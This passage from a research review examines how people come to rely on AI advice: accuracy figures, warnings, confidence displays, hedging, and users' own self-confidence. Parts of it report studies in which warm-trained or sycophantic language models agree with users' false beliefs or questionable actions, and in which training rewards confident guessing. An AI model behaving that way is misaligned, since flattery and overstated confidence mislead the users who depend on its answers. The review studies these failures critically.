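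Participants also had ten practice cases and learned after every decision whether they had been right. They could therefore work out for themselves that the AI was right about 80% of the time, so the stated figure gave them little new information. The figure might be more useful to people who rarely learn the outcomes of their decisions, such as many doctors and managers.

Knowing a system's accuracy on similar cases can still help users in principle. Suppose a program is right on 95% of well-prepared slides and 50% of damaged ones, and a third of slides are damaged. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A pathologist who is right on 60% of both kinds would do best to follow the program on well-prepared slides and keep her own answer on damaged ones, for an accuracy of 83%. If she knew only the program's overall accuracy, she would follow it on both.

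Choosing the groups is the hard part, even with plenty of data. They have to be small enough to separate good performance from bad, but large enough for the percentages to be meaningful. Behzad and colleagues trained their decision tree on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so guessing which was which would succeed half the time. The tree succeeded only 66% of the time.

### Warnings and disclosed limitations

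"80% correct" and "20% wrong" describe the same performance, but people may react to them differently. In 2005, Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how much people used an aid for detecting a letter among other letters. Kim and Song later found that both wordings lowered trust and acceptance of the AI's recommendations compared with giving no figure, with no difference between the two.

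Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, repeated the comparison with 175 students. The students classified fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, always those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Students who had read that 20% of the suggestions were wrong copied fewer of these errors than students who had received no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Students who had read that 80% of the suggestions were correct did not differ significantly from either group.

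Vicente and Matute found no difference between wording that emphasised the risk of error and wording that emphasised accuracy, so their data don't support their conclusion that emphasising the risk works better. Together, these experiments give little reason to think that the wording has a large effect.

Whether an accuracy figure raises or lowers reliance probably depends on what users expected beforehand. A figure of 80% made people follow the AI more in Behzad's experiment but less in Kim and Song's. It will disappoint people who expect a computer to be nearly always right but reassure those who expect little from AI.

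Vicente and Matute also asked the students how often the AI had been wrong. The true rate was 17%. Students given no figure came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. Although the students given no figure had a fair idea of the overall error rate, they copied the most of the AI's errors, which all occurred on one kind of sample.

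A general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced copying in a second experiment, with 198 participants. In a third experiment, participants who saw the warning still made more errors than people who did the task without AI.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling people about a specific weakness in an AI system. They asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 predictions by an AI that classified skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. Some participants first saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Others saw example predictions without this disclosure, or saw no examples.

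The disclosure had an inconsistent effect on how participants rated individual predictions and no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system. The choice of examples had even less effect. Participants who had seen only confident, reliable predictions trusted the AI about as much as those who had seen only shaky ones.

The particular 15 cases that people rated seemed to matter more than the introduction. The cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's measured performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as evidence that participants picked up on how good the predictions were. But part of the effect is arithmetic. If two people both rate their trust at 70%, and the AI was right on 70% of one person's cases and 50% of the other's, their gaps will differ even if neither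 noticed how good the predictions were. The choice of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Nor did participants become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is not surprising, since they never learned the correct diagnoses.

### Seeing a system succeed and fail

Users who learn the outcomes can judge a system by its record, but a short record is unreliable. If a program is right 80% of the time, about one user in nine will see it get all of its first ten cases right, and about one in eight will see it get at least four of them wrong. These two groups will have very different opinions of the same program purely by luck.

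*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much observed errors change what people will pay to use a tool. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and saw it fail once, three times or five times. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

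Mean bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had taken the record at face value and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The actual bids were lower, and they fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted they could get a good diagram out of it, and some may have wanted to avoid losing money. Even so, they responded much less to the errors than the record would seem to justify.

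People were similarly slow to revise their beliefs when Biswas and colleagues asked for them directly. In the experiment, 240 people worked on three tasks with a simulated AI and repeatedly estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a user thinks an AI is 80% accurate, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get 8 cases right and 2 wrong. If it then gets only 5 of the next 10 right, the combined record is 13 out of 20, so by Bayes' rule she should lower her estimate to 65%. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule requires. The user in this example would still believe that the AI was 72% or 73% accurate.

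Participants' beliefs about what the AI could do were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. A user who starts out too optimistic will accept too much of it for some time, and one who starts out too pessimistic will take just as long to benefit from a good system.

People change their bids and estimates slowly, yet Dietvorst's participants gave up on an algorithm after seeing it err. This may be partly because the measures differ. A bid or an estimate can shift a little, but a choice between two advisors is all or nothing, so a small loss of faith can reverse it if the two seemed about equally good. This can't fully explain the results, because some of Dietvorst's participants preferred a person they had just seen do worse than the model. They must have judged the model's errors by a different standard or expected the person to improve.

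### From one task to another

Users can judge a program that only classifies lung tissue by its record on that task. Someone using a chatbot may ask it for a recipe, a tax calculation and a legal letter in one afternoon, but will still have seen it attempt only a tiny fraction of the tasks it could be given. She has to generalise from those few to judge how well it would do the others.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore concentrated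 on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses.

People's generalisations were fairly predictable from the text of the questions. However, these generalisations are suited to human abilities. We expect a person who can do university physics to be able to do school arithmetic, and we are usually right, but a language model may not have learned the two in that order.

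Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can do worse in practice. In it, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users soon see the first model's limits and use it only for arithmetic. When they see the second solve hard calculus problems, they trust it with all three kinds of question. If they ask it 100 questions of each kind, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong, while the first model gets 100 arithmetic questions right and none wrong.

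Users are better off with the more capable model, despite its errors, if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and with the simpler model if a wrong answer does more harm.

The researchers found the same pattern when they used their data to predict where people would deploy real models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes were serious, the largest ones, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones because people would be overconfident about them after a short interaction. The models are now out of date and the people in this analysis were simulated, so the ranking is of little use today. But the same overconfidence can arise with any system whose failures are hard to guess from its successes.

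Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a jagged frontier. To test whether it deters users, Anthis and colleagues arranged for the tool's errors to fall either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would reduce bids more. Earlier studies had found that people think less of a model's accuracy after it makes mistakes on easy tasks. Participants' general expectations of AI, measured by questionnaire, did fall more after the easy errors.

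Anthis and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have been too obvious to mislead participants. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool failed, whether or not this matched their expectations. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't read a sentence, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it is good for. On this view, misplaced reliance comes from unevenness that users can't see, which the experiment did not test.

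Biswas and colleagues studied how people judge the same AI system as they move between tasks. Participants used it to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the tasks. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

The researchers expected a rational user to judge the system afresh on each task, which seems too strict. A system that handles grammar well probably comes from a competent developer, and some of what makes it good at one task may make it good at another. But how much a user should infer from one task about another depends on how closely the system's abilities are related, which a new user can't know. For example, a student who has watched a chatbot correct fifty commas has learned almost nothing about whether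 it gives correct museum opening hours.

### Warmth and agreement

Users can judge a chatbot's manner from its first reply, before they have any record of its accuracy. Manner can be a useful signal in conversation between people, because someone who is making things up may hesitate or contradict herself. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency is weak evidence that a particular answer is correct.

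Friendliness can be misleading. In social psychology, warmth is the impression that someone means well, which is distinct from competence. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to be warmer, then used these conversations to further train five language models released in 2024, including GPT-4o. They compared each retrained model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

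The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will call it a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response" and entertain the idea.

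When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a blunt, neutral style, accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, which suggests that the extra training in itself did not cause the problem. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models, so a developer who checked only those tests could miss the problem.

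The study shows that a warmer version of a model can be less accurate, particularly for users who are upset or mistaken, who most need a correct answer. It measured the models' errors, not how people responded to them, so it doesn't show that users trust warm models more.

Agreement is another signal that loses its value if a chatbot agrees too readily. In the earlier example, the pathologist is right on 60% of slides and the program on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 86% of the time, so she has good reason to feel reassured. If the program always agreed with her, its agreement would give her no information, and she would still be right only 60% of the time. The two kinds of agreement would look the same to her.

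Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair the relationship.

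In two experiments reported in an October 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic AI replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In one of the experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Advice about a quarrel usually can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments can't show how often the advice was correct.

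According to the preprint, this gives developers a reason to train models to be sycophantic. Users' ratings and return visits are usually evidence that a product works, but here they favour the model that is more likely to leave a quarrel unresolved.

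## How the system's stated confidence changes reliance

A system's stated confidence can vary from case to case, unlike an overall accuracy figure. Whether this helps the pathologist depends on where the confidence numbers come from, how she interprets them, and whether she has a better basis for her decision when they are low.

### Calibration and discrimination

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can therefore use the probability of the letter the model chose as its internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) also used questions with short written answers. For these, they then asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it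 gave to "true".

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence strays from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose the program gives 60 slides a confidence of 95% and gets 54 of them (90%) right, and gives another 40 a confidence of 75% and gets 26 (65%) right. Its confidence is 5 points too high in the first group and 10 points too high in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

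An ECE of zero does not make the confidence scores useful. If the program, which is right on 80% of slides, gave 80% confidence for every slide, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the pathologist could not tell from the scores which 20 diagnoses in 100 were wrong. The program would lack discrimination, which is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A program that always gives 80% has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. One that gave 99% to every right diagnosis and 98% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated but have a perfect AUC of 1, and a pathologist who noticed the pattern could correct all its mistakes.

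Real systems fall in between. Suppose the program reports 98% confidence on 50 of the 100 slides and gets 49 right, and reports 62% on the other 50 and gets 31 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.78. The pathologist, who is right on 60% of slides in either half, should still follow it on every slide, because even its low-confidence diagnoses are right slightly more often than hers. A colleague who is right on 70% in either half should overrule it on the low-confidence slides, and would then get 84 slides right instead of 80. Even a good confidence signal helps users choose between the system's answer and their own only if the system is sometimes less likely to be right than they are.

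An AUC of 0.78 is fairly typical of language models. Steyvers and colleagues measured 0.75 to 0.78 for three models that are now several generations old, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In that paper's example, a developer wants to cut a well-calibrated model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers. Because the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers, leaving users with fewer than 40 answers to every 100 questions.

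### Why models guess

Most chatbot users never see a probability that an answer is correct. The crudest sign of a model's confidence is whether it answers at all, and models often answer when they are little better than guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how developers train and test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, guessing scores an average of 0.1 points and abstaining scores 0.

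Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose chance of being right is p scores p − (1 − p)c on average if it answers. This is more than the zero it would get for abstaining only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty is a third of a point, the threshold is 25%, so a blind guess among four options breaks even. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* gives an example of a test instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points.

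The co-author Santosh Vempala called this "behavioral calibration" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The threshold can vary with the context, so the same model could guess in a pub quiz but decline to answer questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of the best-known tests to change their scoring. They argue that adding a few special tests of hallucination (plausible but false output) would do little if the tests that determine a model's ranking still rewarded guesses.

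Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can therefore earn a higher reward by sounding more confident, without being right more often.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward that is higher on average when a model states its confidence honestly. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It scores 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. Suppose its best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Claiming certainty scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while claiming 40% scores 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16.

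If the model states its real chance of being right, p, its average reward is p², so it does best by giving its most likely answer with honest confidence. Deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence would incur no penalty, but they would also receive no reward.

According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, most leading models still rarely decline to answer, so they answer more questions but get many of them wrong.

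Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For example, one model might give 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions, while another gives 50 right and 2 wrong, with both abstaining on the rest. Someone who can't check the answers should prefer the first model if a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as a right one does good, and the second if it does more.

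### What readers infer from the wording

When a model answers, readers have to judge its confidence from the text. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" depend heavily on context, and that models often use them in ways that don't reflect their internal confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information about a model's confidence fails to reach the reader. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The experiment found no evidence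 that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were better at judging the answers on it.

In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations of varying length that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. But they also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and least in answers with no explanation, even though the longer texts did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

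The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones than with the usual explanations. The readers had responded to the actual phrases, but this was a reanalysis of the same data and did not test a chatbot that adjusts its own wording.

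Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. With four options, an answer that is probably wrong can still be the best one available. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

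Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models with informative internal probabilities produce uniformly confident explanations. One is training on human preferences. The other is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, so the explanation is more assertive than the probabilities behind the answer justify.

### When confidence and correctness part ways

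Numbers and labels are less vague than prose, but they can still be ambiguous. For example, 75% confidence counted as high in one earlier study and medium in another. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, therefore used three labels (high, medium and low) to test what happens when confidence misleads. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with five options each, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on exactly half of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right on about 26%.

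On eight puzzles, the AI's stated confidence matched its correctness, with high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. On seven, this was reversed, and on the other five its confidence was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers where confidence matched correctness, but by only 2 points where it did not.

Calibration is a property of many answers together, but Fregosi and colleagues apply the term to single answers when they call the first set of advice calibrated and the second miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated program that attaches 80% confidence to its diagnoses will be wrong on one in five of them, and the experiment's scheme would label each of those errors miscalibrated. An AI that is confident whenever it is right and unsure whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly between its right and wrong answers,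 and the AUCs of real language models fall far short of that. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of discrimination, and the 20-point gain is more than users could expect from better calibration alone.

Participants followed confident advice more readily than hesitant advice, which is enough to produce the result even if they noticed nothing about the AI's calibration. When the advice was wrong and their own first answer right, Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds that they switched with the odds that they kept their answer. The ratio was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. When the advice was right and their first answer wrong, the ratio of the odds of keeping the wrong answer to the odds of switching was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence, so people mostly ignored correct advice when it was presented with low confidence.

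The researchers suggest that participants may nevertheless have sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, because they rated advice as slightly more useful when the two did match (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation is that people can sometimes recognise the solution to a puzzle once they see it. Confidence itself had a much larger effect on these ratings (2.48 for high-confidence advice against 1.87 for low).

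The size of the accuracy gap is less certain than its direction. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each, so the puzzles in one set may have been easier to get right with help.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to testing calibration. They asked 126 people to choose which of three cities each photograph showed. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

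| AI's average confidence | Participants adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in the AI's stated confidence, in either direction, thus removed around two-fifths of the benefit of its advice. Participants accepted too many wrong suggestions when the AI was overconfident and rejected too many right ones when it was underconfident, as we would expect if they took the numbers at face value. For example, someone who is 65% sure of her own answer should switch to the answer of an AI with a 70% chance of being right, but she won't if its stated confidence is 60%.

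Few participants realised that the AI's stated confidence did not match its accuracy. Asked whether its confidence was too low, about right or too high, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, no better than guessing at random. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice task. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but participants trusted the AI's predictions less than people in the first experiment had, although it was still right 70% of the time. An ideal user would only have adjusted the AI's stated confidence up or down by ten points. Lower trust reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI but increased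 under-reliance, and final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Overstated confidence may sometimes help. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the benefit of advice, but Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve users' accuracy. These results could both hold, because exaggerated confidence will help people who give good advice too little weight but lead those who already give it enough weight to rely on it too much. A designer who exaggerates a system's confidence therefore has to know which kind of user she has, and she runs the risk that users will find out.

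### Hedging in words

People often find phrases that express uncertainty more intuitive than percentages, and a chatbot can include them in its answers without a special display. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of phrase with 404 Americans, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could search the internet, and most also saw answers from a fictional search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

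| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy compared with no hedges. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. Hedges could still help because participants relied too much on a system that was right only half the time. Without hedges, participants correctly answered 33% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 65% for people with no AI.

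A hedge can also prompt people to check the answer, which corrects some wrong answers and usually confirms right ones. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

The hedges seem to have helped largely by serving as a general warning about the system, more than by flagging particular answers. Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate when an answer had no hedge (74%) as when it had one (76%), and in both cases they did better than people who never saw a hedge. A general warning helps when a system is right half the time, but if the system were much more accurate, it could easily lead people to reject good answers.

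When Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. They still conclude that the precise language matters, because the impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. But one effect can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably. Within the groups, agreement fell more with the impersonal hedges (from 85% to 71%) than with the first-person ones (from 80% to 73%).

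The only clear difference was that people were less willing to use the system again when it hedged in the first person (2.9 on a five-point scale) than when it hedged impersonally (3.4) or not at all (3.3). As with sycophancy, judging a chatbot by how often people return could therefore favour wording that leaves users less careful.

### Uncertainty about parts of an answer

A single hedge or percentage covers a whole answer, but a long answer may contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed uncertainty information would help. They gave 192 people medical questions with answers from a small 2024 model that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each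 step, and a fourth saw the answer with the less certain words shaded in red.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. A diagram with scores for each reasoning step didn't change agreement, but it discouraged people from checking the answer. Participants who saw it clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web less often. The diagram may have felt like a check in itself, although its scores came from the same model as the answer.

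The scores for the whole answer and for the steps also made people less sure of their own final answers, but did not improve those answers.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display used a different kind of score. The model reported its own confidence in the whole answer and in each step, while the shading came from the probabilities of individual words. Word probabilities can be misleading because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the probability that a model will generate an output is not the probability that the output is true. A model might split its probability between "harmless" and "benign", giving each word a low score even if it assigns a high probability to the diagnosis they share. It might also give every word of a common myth a high probability.

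Word-level shading might therefore work better with better scores. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, while others called it "visual noise". Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's scores without correcting their calibration, because current chatbots would have to do much the same.

### Forecasts given as ranges

Even the best possible system can make uncertain forecasts, because outcomes can depend on things nobody can know in advance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Missing Pieces* with 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. The researchers built a tool that recommended when to work and estimated earnings from past data. Drivers used it for up to seven days of their normal work, so unlike most participants in these experiments, they had their own income at stake.

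Each driver saw one of four versions. The first gave average earnings for the week, and the second gave them for each day. The third gave the weekly average with a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic figure. The fourth gave the same range but described it as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn. All four also gave hourly estimates.

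Before the trial began, drivers who saw ranges trusted the tool more (4.2 on a five-point scale) than those who saw only the weekly average (3.3). The hedged wording cancelled this advantage (3.4). The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's errors more visible.

During the trial, drivers given hedged ranges reported the lowest trust, at 2.8, compared with 3.5 for those given plain ranges. But they were about 27 percentage points more likely than drivers given the weekly average to keep relying on the tool the next day, after adjusting for how their earnings had turned out. Daily estimates had almost the same effect on reliance, also without raising trust.

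Each version had only about a dozen drivers, so these differences might not hold up in a larger sample. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days, and the researchers counted dropping out as a failure to rely on the tool. Some drivers who lost faith in it may have left instead of reporting low trust, in which case the responses of those who stayed would overstate how much drivers trusted the tool. The study didn't test whether relying on the tool increased drivers' earnings.

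Drivers were also about 21 points more likely to keep relying on the tool if they felt they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. Comparing a forecast with one day's earnings is a poor way to judge it, because even an unbiased estimate of average earnings will be too high on many days.

A range gives drivers a better idea of what to expect if they read it as intended. In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they focused somewhat on the optimistic figure. One of the three also lost trust in the tool, partly because he found the pessimistic figure implausibly low. Chen and colleagues had set that figure at the 10th percentile of past earnings, so drivers had earned even less about one time in ten.

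## How the user's own uncertainty changes reliance

The pathologist still has to compare the program's diagnosis with her own, however confident the program sounds. In 1994, Lee and Moray described a similar comparison by operators of automated machinery, who hand over control when they trust the automation more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and otherwise keep it.

This resembles the decision rule given earlier, with the operator's beliefs in place of the actual chances of being right. Those beliefs can be wrong without doing harm. If the pathologist thinks she is right on 75% of slides and the program on 95%, when the true figures are 60% and 80%, she overrates both but is still right to follow the program. If she knows the program's accuracy but thinks she is right on 85% of slides, she will keep her own answers and be right on 60% of slides instead of 80%.

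A user's confidence in particular answers helps her decide when to follow AI advice only if she is surer of the answers she gets right. Suppose she reads equal numbers of ordinary and misleading slides, and is right on 90% of the ordinary ones but only 30% of the misleading ones, while a program is right on 80% of each. If she feels sure about the ordinary slides and unsure about the misleading ones, she can follow the program only on the misleading ones and be right on 85% overall. If she feels surer about the misleading slides, she will follow the program only on the ordinary ones and be right on 55%.

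Users' self-confidence may matter more than their trust in the system. In a chess study by Chong and colleagues, self-confidence had more influence on whether people accepted an AI's advice.

### Whether to use advice, and how much

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, argue that people first decide whether to use advice at all (activation) and then how far to move towards it (integration).

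The evidence comes from experiments with over 1,100 people. In the main experiments, participants judged when a painting was made, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, then saw advice and could move the slider. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI and others believed it came from people, but both groups saw the same advice, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants.

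Depending on the task, participants moved the slider noticeably in only 34% to 55% of cases. On the three tasks where most of them expected an AI to beat the average person, they moved it more often for advice labelled as AI. On the sarcasm task, where 80% expected a person to do better, they moved it more often for advice labelled as human. When they moved it, the label made little difference to how far. Their response also depended on how confident they were, how confident the advice was, and whether the advice agreed with their own judgment. Dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion behaved similarly.

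The evidence about the first stage is stronger than the evidence about the second. The label affected who moved the slider and on which questions, so the people who moved it in the two groups were not strictly comparable. They might have moved it by similar amounts partly because they were different people answering different questions.

The distinction is useful because an average can hide it. In the earlier example about estimating tumour cells, the pathologist should give the program's estimates a weight of 0.8. If her average weight is 0.4, she may be giving every estimate a weight of 0.4, or she may be ignoring the program on half the images and giving it the correct weight of 0.8 on the rest. In the second case, she already knows how to combine the estimates but needs a reason to use the program more often.

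### Hard tasks that feel hard

Task difficulty is one such reason. Psychologists tested its effect by asking students to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting and giving them an algorithm described to them as 70% accurate. Without help, the typical student was right about 95% of the time on easy trials and 52% of the time on hard ones, barely better than chance. Students ignored the algorithm when the task was easy and relied on it when the task was hard.

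The best policy was to copy the algorithm only on the hard trials. With equal numbers of easy and hard trials, a student who did this would be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a student working alone and 70% for one who always copied the algorithm.

The students could follow this policy because faint motion is visibly hard to judge, so they knew when they needed help. Other problems seem easier than they are. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Someone who feels sure of "10 cents" sees no reason to ask for advice.

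People can also be wrong about their ability in general. In 1986, Arkes and colleagues asked people to judge from report cards which students had earned honours, and gave them a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Some participants read that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway, and scored lower than if they had always followed it.

### When self-confidence is wrong

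The experiment in *Knowing About Knowing* tested whether people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on AI. The 249 participants answered logic questions in two batches of six, with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

Participants who overestimated their score in the first batch had switched to the AI's answer in 27% of the cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right (their RAIR). Those who estimated their score correctly had switched in 58% of such cases. The researchers concluded that overestimating their own ability leads people to rely too little on the AI.

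But the comparison is partly circular. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One accepts good advice and scores four, while the other rejects it and scores two. The second person counts as an overestimator because she rejected the advice, even though she was no more confident than the first.

Overconfidence also can't fully explain the overestimators' results, because it should have helped them keep their right answers when the AI was wrong. They kept only 27% of these answers (their RSR), compared with 67% for people who underestimated their score. These figures are rough, since each person saw only two wrong suggestions per batch, but they are consistent with a group that the researchers had in effect selected for low scores.

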